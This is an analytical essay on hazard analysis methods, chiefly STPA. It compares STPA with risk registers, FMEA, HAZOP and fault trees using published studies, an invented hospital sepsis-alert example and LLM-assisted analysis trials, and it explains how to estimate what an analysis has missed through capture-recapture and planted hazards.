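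Harm to a group can build up even when no single command looks worse than the rest. Suppose 500 of the hospital's patients develop sepsis in a year, 400 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. The software misses 32 cases in the majority group (8 per cent) and 20 in the minority group (20 per cent). All 52 cases belong in the same cell of the table, "no alert while a patient has untreated sepsis", and nobody looking at them one by one would see the difference in rates.

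The method can handle this if the team lists a loss in step one such as "patients in one group receive worse care than others". The team would then ask what the committee needs to know, and find that the committee's monthly totals do not break down missed cases by group. But someone has to think of the loss first. The hospital's register got its row on bias from published lists, and Rismani and colleagues likewise refer analysts to published classifications of AI harms to find losses.

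### Adapting the method

Rismani and colleagues used their experience to write a guide called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) for people with no training in system safety. They analysed the sepsis warning, the image generators, and a program that learns by trial and error how much insulin to give a diabetic patient. They drew three boundaries for each case, which gave nine control diagrams. In the sepsis case, the first boundary enclosed data collection and processing, the second enclosed model building, and the third enclosed the model's use on the ward.

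They concluded that STPA's steps apply to AI with only a few changes, and sorted the unsafe control actions into three kinds. The first is malfunctions, such as a pump that releases too little insulin. The second is bad design decisions or misuse. In the sepsis case, the data team might pick clinical variables that already reflect a clinician's suspicion of sepsis, and a model trained on them could look accurate while flagging only cases that clinicians already suspect. The third is poor coordination, such as when developers receive safety requirements that are wrong or that arrive too late to act on before a launch.

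Drawing the diagrams also raised the question of whether physicians may ignore the sepsis warning, which a test of the model would not raise. The warning is information for physicians if they may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to use it, the software constrains them, and the positions of the software and the physicians in the hierarchy change. For the image generators, the analysts found no feedback from the data scientists to the person who set the safety requirements for the data.

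The evidence for PHASE is modest. The lead author carried out the analyses, four graduate students tried an early draft of the guide, and nobody compared PHASE's findings with those of another method. The analyses show that people can apply STPA to AI systems, but not that it finds more than the alternatives.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, most often self-driving vehicles. It found that most of the papers covered only the system in operation and ignored how developers had built the model; the survey's table shows just two that included development. It also found that the smallest unit of analysis in all 31 was a whole component, so none of them examined the model's inner workings.

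Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, and for the layers inside a neural network. They tried it on an emergency brake whose software learns from rewards and penalties. In the development loops, they found that a designer could leave a secondary goal out of the rewards, causing the trained brake to behave badly on the road. Inside the network, they found that a filter could cover too wide an area and extract too little information. Calling a badly sized filter an unsafe control action is a stretch, and finding it took knowledge of neural networks that most safety analysts lack.

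Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA "comprehensive" at identifying hazards and STPA "partial". They rate DeepSTPA's cost and difficulty "high" and STPA's "low". These ratings are their own judgements, and they give no hazard counts or hours of work to support them. The STPA they used for comparison was another team's analysis of a basic braking system. STPA can also cover a system's development. The hospital's team included the vendor's retraining in an ordinary control structure and found the problem with the records there. DeepSTPA is probably most useful as a reminder to include development in the analysis.

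The system that Crombie and Byrne analysed uses two language-processing models to look for risks in the weekly reports that Aerospace Corporation managers write about their customers. One model flags passages with a negative tone, and the other flags passages that closely resemble those about other customers, in case several customers share a problem. People then review the flagged passages.

Crombie and Byrne list eight hazards, one of which is that managers leave bad news out of their reports. No test of either model would reveal that, which is a good reason to analyse the whole system. Other entries, such as malware in an open-source model, are causes, not hazards, by Leveson and Thomas's definition. The mitigations specific to AI included choosing suitable training data and monitoring what goes into the model. Many of the rest were ordinary management, such as staffing, education and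 peer review. This fits STAMP's view that accidents come from weak control more often than from broken parts, though an engineer might be disappointed to find so many ordinary measures after 13 control structures.

### Hours and training

The most specific figures on how long the analysis takes come from Klein, who is an enthusiast for the method. He says that he and the developers of Google's road-closure program found three design flaws in their first 90-minute session. By the end, five engineers had spent a total of 27 hours and found seven flaws. That total includes fixing the flaws, which was quick because nobody had built the program yet. The average was less than four hours per flaw, which is good for a design review.

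They had analysed only about 20 per cent of the control structure. At the same rate, analysing all of it would have taken 135 hours. Klein says that Google's teams rarely have time to complete an STPA, and usually stop at about a fifth because they have already found so much. Stopping there is a sensible use of limited time, but it leaves most of the control structure unexamined, and a manager who hears only that the team "did an STPA" would not know that.

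The analysis would take similar effort at the invented hospital. If five people spent ten minutes on each of 88 scenarios, step four alone would take 73 hours of staff time, some of it from physicians and the vendor's engineer. The register took an afternoon workshop and a few interviews. The hospital would also have to redo part of the analysis whenever the vendor changed how it retrained the model.

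Training people in STPA also takes time. Klein describes himself as a former "STPA hater" who needed time to see the point, and Snover says that people have to work through it a couple of times. Hong and colleagues cite interview studies in which developers were reluctant to fit hazard analysis into fast, exploratory work without more support from managers. Teaching developers to do the analysis themselves would save money on specialists, but Hong and colleagues worry that developers would do it more superficially.

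### Handing part of the work to a language model

Much of the work is repetitive, so researchers have tried giving it to language models. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that even a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. They also report that fewer than half of a model's outputs were correct in one earlier trial, and about half in another.

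Their own results look much better. They gave GPT-4o a control diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes from Leveson and Thomas's handbook, along with lists of losses and hazards, and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions. People familiar with STPA judged 39 correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. Of 50 loss scenarios, they judged 49 correct and useful, 1 correct but useless, and none incorrect.

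The figure for scenarios is hard to believe. The analysis was of an aircraft's brakes, but the lists of hazards included some from other systems in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those. One described a satellite that could not collect scientific data because of a communication error. The judges marked all 22 correct and useful. Without them, at most 27 of the 50 were useful for analysing the brakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen the handbook's worked examples in training, since the handbook is public.

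The researchers did not count what the model missed when it wrote unsafe control actions and scenarios. They did count misses in a simpler task, in which GPT-4o decided which hazards could lead to which losses in five of the handbook's examples. Across 75 hazard-loss pairs, it missed none of the handbook's links and added nine. Some of the nine were arguably right, such as the link between a bystander's unnecessary exposure to radiation and physical injury to a patient or bystander.

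Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, directly measured omissions of components, but not of hazards. They asked several language models to list the sensors, controllers and actuators in 100 patents, and compared the lists with reference answers. One query found 65.6 per cent of the components. Merging the answers to four differently worded queries raised this to 92.1 per cent, and most of the gain came from the second query.

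Chen and Fleming argue that omissions should shrink exponentially as independent queries accumulate. If the queries really were independent, four of them would miss

0.344 × 0.344 × 0.344 × 0.344 = 0.014

or 1.4 per cent of the components. They actually missed 7.9 per cent, more than five times as many. Some components were apparently hard to find however the question was worded, which Chen and Fleming put down to the ambiguity of ordinary language. A controller missed in step two takes all its questions with it.

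Repeating a run can be misleading in the same way. When Tetteh and colleagues reran every model except GPT-4o with different random settings, the number of unsafe control actions usually varied by 12 per cent or less. A team using one of those four models could easily take that consistency as a sign that little was missing, but across all five models the longest lists were four times as long as the shortest. Tetteh and colleagues did not check how many of the listed actions were correct or how many real ones were missing. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

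Tetteh and colleagues also ran STPA on their own tool and derived eight rules for tools of its kind, such as keeping a log of every request to the model. In an early run, the tool appeared to find all eight by itself only with its fullest instructions. The effect disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings. A pair of older models found six of the eight rules with no special instructions and three with the full set. This is a good reason to distrust any such tool tested only once.

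Language models reduce the work of writing an analysis much more than the work of checking it. Hong and colleagues say that GPT-4o went through all 145 losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. A person who spent one minute checking each of the 1,159 hazards it listed would need about 19 hours. The hospital would do better to have its own staff draw the control structure, because omissions there do the most damage. It would then ask a model to suggest contexts for each cell of the table, a few at a time, and have a nurse and a physician accept or reject them.

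## What studies comparing the methods found

One author wrote both of the hospital's lists, so comparing them can't show which method finds more hazards. Studies in which different people analysed the same system provide better evidence, but they compare STPA with FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and similar methods, not with an ordinary risk register.

### An experiment with 21 students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA at the University of Stuttgart. The researchers randomly assigned 21 students to three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. The groups used the methods in different orders so that no method would always have the strongest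 group or the easiest system.

The students had a one-hour lecture, two hours of training in each method and up to two hours for each analysis. They wrote safety requirements for the software, such as "the doors must not open while the train is moving". Each group then merged its members' requirements into a single list, producing nine lists in total.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report a mean, median and standard deviation for each method. Since each set of figures summarises only three lists, the separate results can be calculated from it. For example, the fault tree groups had a median "coverage" of 0.3 and a mean of 0.4, so the other two values must add up to 0.9, and only 0.3 and 0.6 give the published standard deviation. The table shows the results for all three methods, with the published means in brackets.

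| Method | "Recall" | "Coverage" | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 0.18, 0.21, 0.30 (0.231) | 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 (0.400) | 80, 86, 98 (88) |
| FMEA | 0.30, 0.32, 0.36 (0.326) | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 (0.633) | 90, 93, 99 (94) |
| STPA | 0.40, 0.46, 0.47 (0.443) | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 (0.700) | 112, 115, 120 (116) |

"Recall" normally means the share of the right answers found. Here it is the number of requirements from one method divided by the number from all three. The three means add up to exactly 1. If the total counted each distinct requirement only once, any overlap between methods would push the sum above 1. The methods almost certainly did overlap, since any sensible analysis of train doors would include a requirement that they not open at speed. The figures are therefore shares of everything the students wrote down, including repeats. Each method would score 0.333 whether all three produced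 the same ten requirements or each produced ten different ones.

The shares still show who wrote the longest lists. They fit together in only one way that makes each system's total 1: 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 for one system, 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18 for another, and 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21 for the third. STPA came first every time. If the methods were equally productive, the probability of that would be

1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27

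or about 4 per cent. This is moderately good evidence that novices write more requirements with STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's own test gives a probability of about 2 per cent for the difference between STPA and FMEA, but it treats the results as independent. Shares of a fixed total are not independent, because one longer list lowers the other two shares even if those lists stay the same.

A longer list of requirements is not necessarily better. Nobody checked the requirements against a list of known hazards, and a group that wrote "the doors must not open between stations" and "the doors must not open above walking pace" would presumably have counted them as two requirements, though they overlap.

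"Coverage" in this experiment is the share of requirement types that a method produced, such as those about missing inputs or wrong outputs, not the share of hazards found. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report means of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.70, but their results table shows that these are medians. The true means put FMEA much closer to STPA. All nine values are tenths, which suggests that there were ten types. If so, the three STPA lists covered 21 of a possible 30 and the three FMEA lists covered 19. The types also came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which includes missing feedback, a flaw that analysts using STPA are instructed to look for.

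Fault trees did worst on both measures, but they were at a disadvantage because each tree covers only one unwanted event. A group that spent its two hours on "doors open while moving" would have written little about doors that trap a passenger.

STPA produced the most requirements per minute, about 10 per cent more than FMEA and 45 per cent more than fault trees, but Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call it the least efficient method because it took the longest. One STPA group used the full 120 minutes and might have found more requirements with extra time.

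The students rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. They liked drawing control structures less than drawing trees or tables, which fits Holthaus's experience of teaching the diagrams at Google. Few had any background in safety analysis, and those who did had learned fault trees or FMEA, so prior knowledge probably didn't give STPA an advantage. Neither researcher invented STPA, but Abdulkhaleq has written a book on building it into software development.

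### Two analysts and one braking system

An experienced analyst might do better than a student with any method. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) used researchers instead of students, but only one for each method. Both analysed a forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. Sulaman had analysed it with STPA in an earlier study, and Beer then applied FMEA to the same documents without looking at the earlier results.

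In a comparison by Sulaman and colleagues, STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. They counted 30 distinct hazards, of which 13 were on both lists, 9 came only from STPA and 8 only from FMEA. But their table of matches pairs 11 STPA hazards with 13 FMEA hazards, because two STPA entries were each broad enough to match two FMEA entries. That leaves 11 hazards that only STPA found, not 9, and the percentages in their breakdown by type also work only with 11. On the corrected count, STPA found 22 of the 30 hazards and FMEA found 19.

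Only STPA found that the car might brake for no reason after a false collision signal. STPA's question about commands "given when unsafe" should bring out this hazard, whereas FMEA's questions about failure led Beer mostly to brakes that don't work when needed. Only FMEA found that the system might fail to hand control of the brakes back to the driver, or fail to take it over again, and that an attacker might impersonate a sensor.

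The handover failures were serious. Beer scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the three numbers. Three failures shared the highest score, 80, and STPA had missed two of them. One might expect a control-structure analysis to find these two first, because both concern the transfer of control between a person and a program.

The quality of the STPA may partly explain why Sulaman and colleagues found no major difference in the types of hazard. Its 14 "commands or events" include readings from the radar and the speed sensors, which Leveson and Thomas would treat as feedback. Several of its hazards, such as "system dysfunction due to failure of object detection system", are effectively component failures. An STPA written this way resembles an FMEA, so similar results are to be expected.

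Neither analyst found any hazard involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system has too little human input. But the system warns the driver and lets the driver override the brakes. After a week of false warnings, a driver could easily start to ignore them, as the hospital's nurses do.

STPA did better at identifying causes. It listed late or missing messages for most hazards, while the FMEA often gave only "software defect". The FMEA was more useful for setting priorities because it produced scores. The two analyses took about the same time, according to an estimate made afterwards.

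The study had only one analyst per method, so differences in the results could come from the method or the person. Beer had 20 years of experience in industry, and Sulaman had at most five years in research. Two people using the same method would also have produced different lists, and nobody tested how different. If two FMEA analysts typically had only half their findings in common, the hospital could gain as much by asking a second person to repeat an analysis as by learning a new method.

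Sulaman and colleagues, who had no part in developing STPA, conclude that the methods complement each other, which is a fair reading of the two lists. The overlap between such lists can also help to estimate how many hazards both analysts missed.

### The fire at the fertilizer plant

Leveson describes a 2022 study by Jamal and others as the most scientific and useful comparison of STPA with HAZOP. The study examined the part of a fertilizer plant that removes carbon dioxide from process gas. Before the plant opened, a large team led by facilitators with decades of experience did a HAZOP, and independent reviewers checked it for gaps. The team produced 436 actions, mostly about alarms, automatic shutdowns, procedures and conditions such as "no flow".

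The plant later had a hydrogen fire. One contributing factor was that a valve supplying seal gas was not designed to close when the methanator, a reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane, shut down automatically. The HAZOP had not identified the need for the valve to close.

A second team then applied STPA to the same system. Its members also had more than a decade of experience with their method, but they knew the plant less well. They did not know about the fire and could use only information from before the plant opened. According to Leveson, they identified the causes of the fire and the changes that would have prevented it, with less than half as many people and in less than half the time. If "time" means the length of the study, that is under a quarter of the person-hours.

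Leveson lists eleven kinds of problem that the HAZOP did not adequately consider. They fall into roughly four groups:

- **Design of the automation.** The logic was missing or unsafe, the design lacked a safety function that it needed, or an automatic shutdown worked in almost every case except one.
- **Information and people.** Controllers lacked feedback. Operators misunderstood the automation, designers had not tested their assumptions about operators, and there were gaps in procedures or training.
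- **Several controllers at once.** A program could shut down equipment downstream while an operator was ordering a valve to open.
- **Common causes.** One event could defeat two safeguards that the designers had treated as independent.

A register also tends to miss many of these hazards because of its form. Both methods found ordinary physical problems, such as a blocked valve.

The study shows that an STPA team can find a real flaw that a thorough HAZOP has missed. It cannot show how often that happens, because the researchers carried out the STPA on a plant where the HAZOP had already missed something. As an invented example, suppose each method finds 90 of every 100 serious flaws, and the flaws one method misses are no harder than usual to find with the other. If researchers look only at the ten flaws that HAZOP missed, STPA will find nine and HAZOP none, although the methods are equally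 good. The result would be reversed if they looked only at flaws that STPA had missed.

A fairer test would be to apply both methods to a set of new plants and wait to see what goes wrong. That could take decades, because serious fires are rare. Researchers could get an answer sooner by testing the methods on past accidents, if the team using each method didn't know about the accidents and nobody chose the cases because one method had failed.

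Leveson also doesn't say how many recommendations the STPA team made, so readers can't compare that number with the 436. Nor does she mention anything that the HAZOP found and STPA missed. There may have been nothing, but the HAZOP team had more plant experts and more time, so it would be expected to notice a few things that the smaller team did not. The STPA team could also question people who knew the plant. The answers had to come from old documents, but someone who knows about a fire may answer a question about the seal gas more carefully than one about a pump.

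The study's independence is doubtful too. The authors' names are scrambled in Leveson's reference, but they appear to include John P. Thomas, who wrote STPA's handbook with Leveson and had earlier extended the method in his MIT thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*. The result may still be right, but developers of the method apparently helped run the comparison and also reported it.

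### Other comparisons, and who made them

Much of the earlier literature has the same problem. Sulaman and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA came from people who had developed STPA or helped develop it. In one of the two they describe, Ishimatsu, Leveson and others compared STPA with the fault trees used to certify a Japanese cargo spacecraft that supplies the International Space Station. STPA found all the causes in the fault trees and others, including flaws in software and system design. In the other, Fleming, Leveson and others analysed a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, and derived 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official documents.

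Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a third study, in which Leveson's group compared STPA with the standard safety assessment for civil aircraft, using a wheel brake as the example. STPA identified hazards that the standard process missed, especially in software, human behaviour and operations.

These results agree with one another and concern real or realistic designs. But in each case the inventors of a method applied it after others had finished, and a fresh analysis by any competent team will usually add something. The spacecraft comparison is more informative than the other two because it also reports that STPA found everything on the earlier list. However, someone who favors STPA is probably not the best judge of whether a cause on the old list really appears on the new one.

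Comparisons can also be biased against STPA. Leveson complains that published comparisons often match experts in HAZOP with beginners in STPA, and that the beginners do it badly on systems too simple to show its strengths. The collision avoidance study supports her point about unequal expertise. Sceptics can dismiss any study by STPA's developers as partial, and supporters can dismiss any study by outsiders as incompetent. A study could answer both objections if outsiders designed it and judged the results, while experts in each method carried out the analyses.

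*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compares STPA with Functional Hazard Analysis, which asks what would happen if each of a system's functions were lost or went wrong. It concludes that STPA is better for systems made up of several interacting, software-heavy systems. That conclusion is based partly on how the two analysis processes work, as well as on the quality of the requirements they produce.

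### Google's figures

Google has probably used STPA on more software than most companies. According to the programme entry for *STPA for Software Systems* (2025), a talk by Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, Barroso alone has spent five years applying STPA and its companion method for investigating accidents to dozens of the company's critical systems.

In their article for USENIX, Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that STPA found "hundreds of scenarios" in some of Google's most complex systems before any of those scenarios had led to an outage. Google dealt with them through quick patches and planned redesign. Falzone and Treynor Sloss put the effort at "engineer-weeks" per analysis, which is consistent with the 135 hours (about three and a half working weeks for one engineer) projected for Klein's road-closure example.

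The hours are believable and useful for budgeting. The scenarios are harder to interpret, because Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't say how many of the hundreds would have caused an outage if nobody had acted. There is also no comparison group, which matters because five good engineers who spend several weeks looking for flaws in a complicated system will find some with almost any method, or with none.

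Klein's road-closure figures have the same limitation, because no second team spent as long reviewing the same design in the usual way. He also chose the example for a podcast, and podcast guests usually choose analyses that found something.

All these figures come from people who promote the method inside Google. They also work with its developers. The class that Thomas and colleagues taught in March 2026 had one teacher from MIT and two from Google. According to its podcast, Google is adapting the "pure" form of STPA to make it more practical for commercial software, so Google's results may not apply to the version in the handbook.

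Google could settle much of this with records it presumably already has, by comparing outages before and after the analysis in the systems it analysed and in similar systems it did not. Engineers probably chose the most troublesome systems first, which would make a simple comparison misleading. Google could avoid this bias by choosing the next twenty systems to analyse at random from a list of forty.

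### How far the results apply to a risk register

Even if STPA finds hazards that HAZOP misses, it does not necessarily find even more that a risk register misses. The argument that it does rests on the assumption that ten people in a workshop would be unlikely to notice the seal gas valve that an expert HAZOP team overlooked.

This argument is fairly strong for hazards that arise from commands and feedback. The workshop has no step that requires someone to ask about each command, and in the invented hospital it produced nothing about alerts that clear themselves or thresholds that take effect too early.

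The argument is weaker for other hazards, because the methods miss things for different reasons. FMEA tends to overlook problems between components, but people in a workshop can raise them. A nurse might mention that her colleagues ignore the alert on night shifts, which an FMEA of the software would never find. A register can also include events outside the scope of all these analyses, such as the vendor's insolvency. We therefore can't infer the size of any lead STPA has over a register from its lead over FMEA.

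Some evidence suggests that the format itself influences what people find. Sulaman and colleagues describe an experiment by Stålhane and Sindre that compared FMEA with misuse cases, which describe how a user's interaction with a system could go wrong. Misuse cases were better for finding failures in user interaction, and FMEA was better for finding failures in the system's inner workings. People found more of what the format directed them to look at, which supports the general idea of a structural miss, though a register directs people much less than either of those formats.

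STPA took 23 per cent longer than FMEA in the Stuttgart experiment and about the same time in the collision avoidance study. But at the hospital, STPA would take far longer than the register, so some of its advantage would come from the extra time. A fair comparison would give the register's team the same number of hours, which it could use to do more interviews, cover more wards and read the published lists properly.

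The systems in these studies also differ from the sepsis alert because train doors, brakes and a gas-treatment unit have designs an analyst can read, and they don't change when someone retrains a model. The evidence that STPA handles interactions between controllers probably carries over to the nurse, the committee and the vendor, because people and organisations are much the same in both settings. None of the studies that reported numbers tested whether STPA helps find what a model has learned wrongly.

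Leveson's Black Hawk study comes closest to comparing control-structure analysis with a risk register. But the official assessors had scored only component failures, so the study doesn't show how a good register workshop would have done.

A direct test would not be difficult to run. A hospital group about to install the same sepsis alert at ten sites could choose five at random to write a register and have the other five do an STPA, with equal hours and equally experienced facilitators. Over the next two years, it would collect every incident and near miss from all ten sites. Clinicians who did not know which method each site had used would then check which of these events each site had foreseen. The group would need to pool the events because a site that finds and fixes a hazard may never have the incident that would show the hazard was real.

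## How to estimate what a safety analysis has missed

A trial at ten hospitals would take two years, but the team at the invented hospital wants to know now how much the analysis it just finished has missed. Nobody knows how many hazards exist, so every way of estimating coverage replaces that total with something people can count, such as the entries on a published list or the hazards a second team found. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well that substitute represents the full set of hazards.

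Chemical engineers have the same problem with HAZOP and similar reviews. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and say that HAZOP and FMEA do not guarantee that every hazard is found. According to *Comparing PHA Review Techniques*, a 2012 conference paper, investigations of industrial disasters show that review meetings miss hazards, yet a "check the box" mentality persists.

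### Comparing the analysis with a list

The cheapest check is to take somebody else's list and see how much of it the analysis contains:

agreement = entries on the list that the analysis contains ÷ entries on the list

Suppose the hospital compares its register with the twelve risks in NIST's profile for generative AI. The rows on bias, privacy and ransomware match three entries, which gives a score of 25 per cent. A generous reader would also match the row on untrained staff to "human-AI configuration" and the row on the vendor's insolvency to "value chain", which raises the score to 42 per cent. If the team first removes the seven entries it considers irrelevant to a sepsis alert, such as obscene content and help with weapons, the same five matches give 100 per cent. The register still contains nothing about patients who receive antibiotics they do not need, and the score doesn't reflect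 that gap because NIST's list doesn't include this risk either.

The score measures agreement with the list, so an incomplete list makes it less informative. The "recall" figures from the Stuttgart experiment have a similar weakness because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared each method's results only with what students had written using all three methods.

A log of real incidents makes a better list because it doesn't depend on what a committee could imagine. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* describes such a check on two teams' FMEAs of how a hospital used the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams included the main steps of the process, but neither included omitted doses, the failure staff most often reported to the hospital trust's incident database. Other health professionals who saw the teams' results thought of further failures.

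Incident logs also miss some hazards. A missed dose leaves a blank on a chart that the next nurse can see and report. But if a physician gives antibiotics to a patient who has only a virus, the patient recovers and probably nobody reports anything. An analysis that found exactly the hazards in the log would therefore miss unnecessary antibiotics too.

### Counting answered questions

STPA allows a second kind of count, because the control actions determine how many questions the team has to answer:

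completion = questions answered ÷ questions asked

The hospital answered all 24 questions, so its completion score was 100 per cent. But its table had no control action for switching off the alert. Adding one would bring four more questions, and the score would fall to 24 of 28, or 86 per cent. If the team then learned that the nurse in charge tells new staff which alerts to ignore, it would have another four questions and a score of 24 of 32, or 75 per cent. Because the score falls as the team finds out more about the ward, a manager who rewards high completion discourages teams from investigating further.

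The count is still useful for finding blanks. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a report for Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, Taylor argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have yet to investigate. A half-filled table shows them this, at least for the types it lists.

The answers also vary in quality. Primatech's *Completeness of Scenario Identification in PHA*, a consultancy's technical note, points out that every such method relies on a team brainstorming and judging which events are credible. A team can answer a question and still miss a real hazard because it dismisses the danger as far-fetched. Cameron and colleagues argue that only an approach covering the whole system, including people, can provide completeness. Covering the whole system may be necessary, but it can't be sufficient, because a team can also draw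 the system incorrectly.

### Two teams and the overlap between them

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then checking what share of a second catch has the mark. This is capture-recapture. Health researchers use it on records of people. *No one data source captures all*, for example, uses it to estimate how many maternal deaths the official reports missed in Banten Province, Indonesia. With two teams of safety analysts, the formula is

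estimated total = found by team A × found by team B ÷ found by both

Suppose team A finds 40 hazards, team B finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The estimated total is

40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Team B found 20 of team A's 40 hazards, which is half. If team B found half of all hazards, its own 30 are half of the total, so the total is about 60. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 hazards, so they missed about 10, and their combined coverage is about 83 per cent.

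The formula breaks down when the lists have nothing in common, since it would then divide by zero. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a version by Chapman that avoids this by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end. It gives

41 × 31 ÷ 21 − 1 = 59.5

for the two teams, which is practically the same. The margin of error matters more. Even if every assumption holds, a standard calculation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 26 missed hazards.

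Software engineers have used the method in code and document inspections to decide whether to keep looking for defects. If most defects appear on only one inspector's list, the inspectors have probably missed many more. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies the method to software that many outside testers examine at once, treating each batch of their reports as another catch.

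Capture-recapture needs separate lists. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) gives the three counts needed from two inspectors: defects found only by the first, only by the second, and by both. If everyone in a workshop writes on one whiteboard, there is no record of who found what. The hospital could keep that record by asking four people to spend only an hour writing their own lists before the workshop starts.

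### Applying the formula to published comparisons

In the study of the collision avoidance system by Sulaman and colleagues, the STPA found 22 hazards and the FMEA found 19 on the corrected count, with 11 in common. The estimated total is

22 × 19 ÷ 11 = 38

The two analysts found 30 hazards between them, so about 8 were missing. The study's own figures are 21 hazards for the FMEA and 13 found by both analysts, which gives an estimated total of about 36, with only 5 or 6 missing. But both analysts overlooked human error, and the formula can't include hazards of that kind, so 8 is probably too low.

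*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* points to larger gaps in healthcare. It compares a healthcare version of FMEA with SWIFT, the Structured What-If Technique, on the same service. Each method found less than half of the hazards on the other's list. By the logic of capture-recapture, each therefore found less than half of all the hazards, and the two together found less than three-quarters (1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). Of the 12 hazards that the FMEA rated highest among those needing action, SWIFT fully matched none, partly matched five and missed seven, including recording the wrong dose and failing to make sure that a patient understood a new dose.

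Those estimates could be too pessimistic, because the two methods direct people to different kinds of hazard. In an extreme case, one team looks only at software and another only at staffing. Each finds all 30 hazards in its own area, with 2 hazards belonging to both areas. The formula gives 30 × 30 ÷ 2 = 450 hazards, but there are only 58, and the teams have found them all.

Somebody also has to decide which hazards match. The researchers in Banten could match two records of a death by the woman's name, her husband's name, her address and the date, but hazards have no such identifiers. One of the main concerns identified using SWIFT, a failure or delay in referring patients, was so broad that it overlapped with several entries in the FMEA without properly matching any of them.

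The choice of matching rule can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose a strict reader rejects 5 of the 20 matches between teams A and B. The estimated total rises to 40 × 30 ÷ 15 = 80. The teams now have 55 distinct hazards, so the estimated number missed rises from 10 to 25, although nobody has learned anything new about the system. The hospital should set its matching rule before anyone calculates a total, and report the result under both a strict and a lenient rule.

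### Why agreement proves little

Two teams in the same line of work tend to find the same obvious hazards and miss the same subtle ones, which increases the overlap between their findings and lowers the estimated total. The table shows an invented system with 100 hazards, 40 obvious and 60 subtle. Within each category, the teams find hazards independently.

| | Hazards | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both, on average |
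|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 32 | 24 | 19.2 |
| Subtle | 60 | 8 | 6 | 0.8 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The totals are again 40, 30 and 20, so the formula still gives 60 hazards with 10 missed, but the teams have missed 50.

The capture-recapture estimate includes only hazards that at least one team had some chance of finding. Suppose neither team at the hospital speaks to the vendor's engineer, so neither can learn how retraining uses the patient records. If 25 more hazards can't be found without that information, the true total is 25 higher, but the three counts and the estimate stay the same.

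This is why agreement between two risk registers is weak evidence that they are complete. If two hospitals each list 30 risks and share 28, the formula estimates a total of 32. They have already found 32 between them, so the estimate implies that none are missing. But if both hospitals ran similar workshops and copied rows from the same published lists, they would agree about as closely whether the true total was 32 or 300.

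Adding more lists helps with some of these problems. Two lists give three counts, and the analyst needs all three to estimate the total number of hazards and each team's chance of finding one, so they can't also test whether the teams were independent. Three lists give seven counts, enough to test for some kinds of dependence. *Capture-recapture methodology to study rare conditions using surveillance data*, a study of fragile X syndrome and muscular dystrophy in South Carolina, uses models that adjust for dependence between lists of patients. Other models allow for some bugs or hazards being harder to find than others, but none of these models can reveal a class of hazards that every list leaves out.

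The most useful remedy is to choose teams that are likely to miss different hazards. A team of night nurses and a team of the vendor's engineers would miss fewer of the same hazards than two teams of hospital managers would. The estimate might then be too high, as with the software and staffing teams, but a hospital deciding whether to keep looking would usually prefer that to an estimate that is too low.

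### Planting hazards

A team can also test itself by having a colleague outside the team introduce hazards into a copy of the design documents. The colleague might delete the report through which the committee learns of missed cases, or give two committees authority over the same threshold. The team then analyses the copy without knowing what has changed. Software testers call this technique error seeding.

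recovery rate = planted hazards found ÷ hazards planted

If the team finds 7 of 10 planted hazards, its recovery rate is 70 per cent. If it also finds 42 real hazards, the estimated total of real hazards is 42 ÷ 0.7 = 60.

Ten planted hazards are too few for a precise estimate. If the team recovers seven of them, the 95 per cent interval for the share of hazards it finds runs from about 35 to 93 per cent, so the real total could be anywhere from 45 to 120. A team that finds only 35 per cent of hazards would recover seven or more of the ten about once in 40 tries. Planting 100 hazards and recovering 70 would narrow the interval to between 60 and 79 per cent, but a design with six control actions is too small for 100 planted hazards.

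The comparison of HAZOP and STPA after a hydrogen fire was a similar test with a single real hazard. The STPA team found it, but the 95 per cent interval for a detection rate based on one hazard runs from 3 to 100 per cent.

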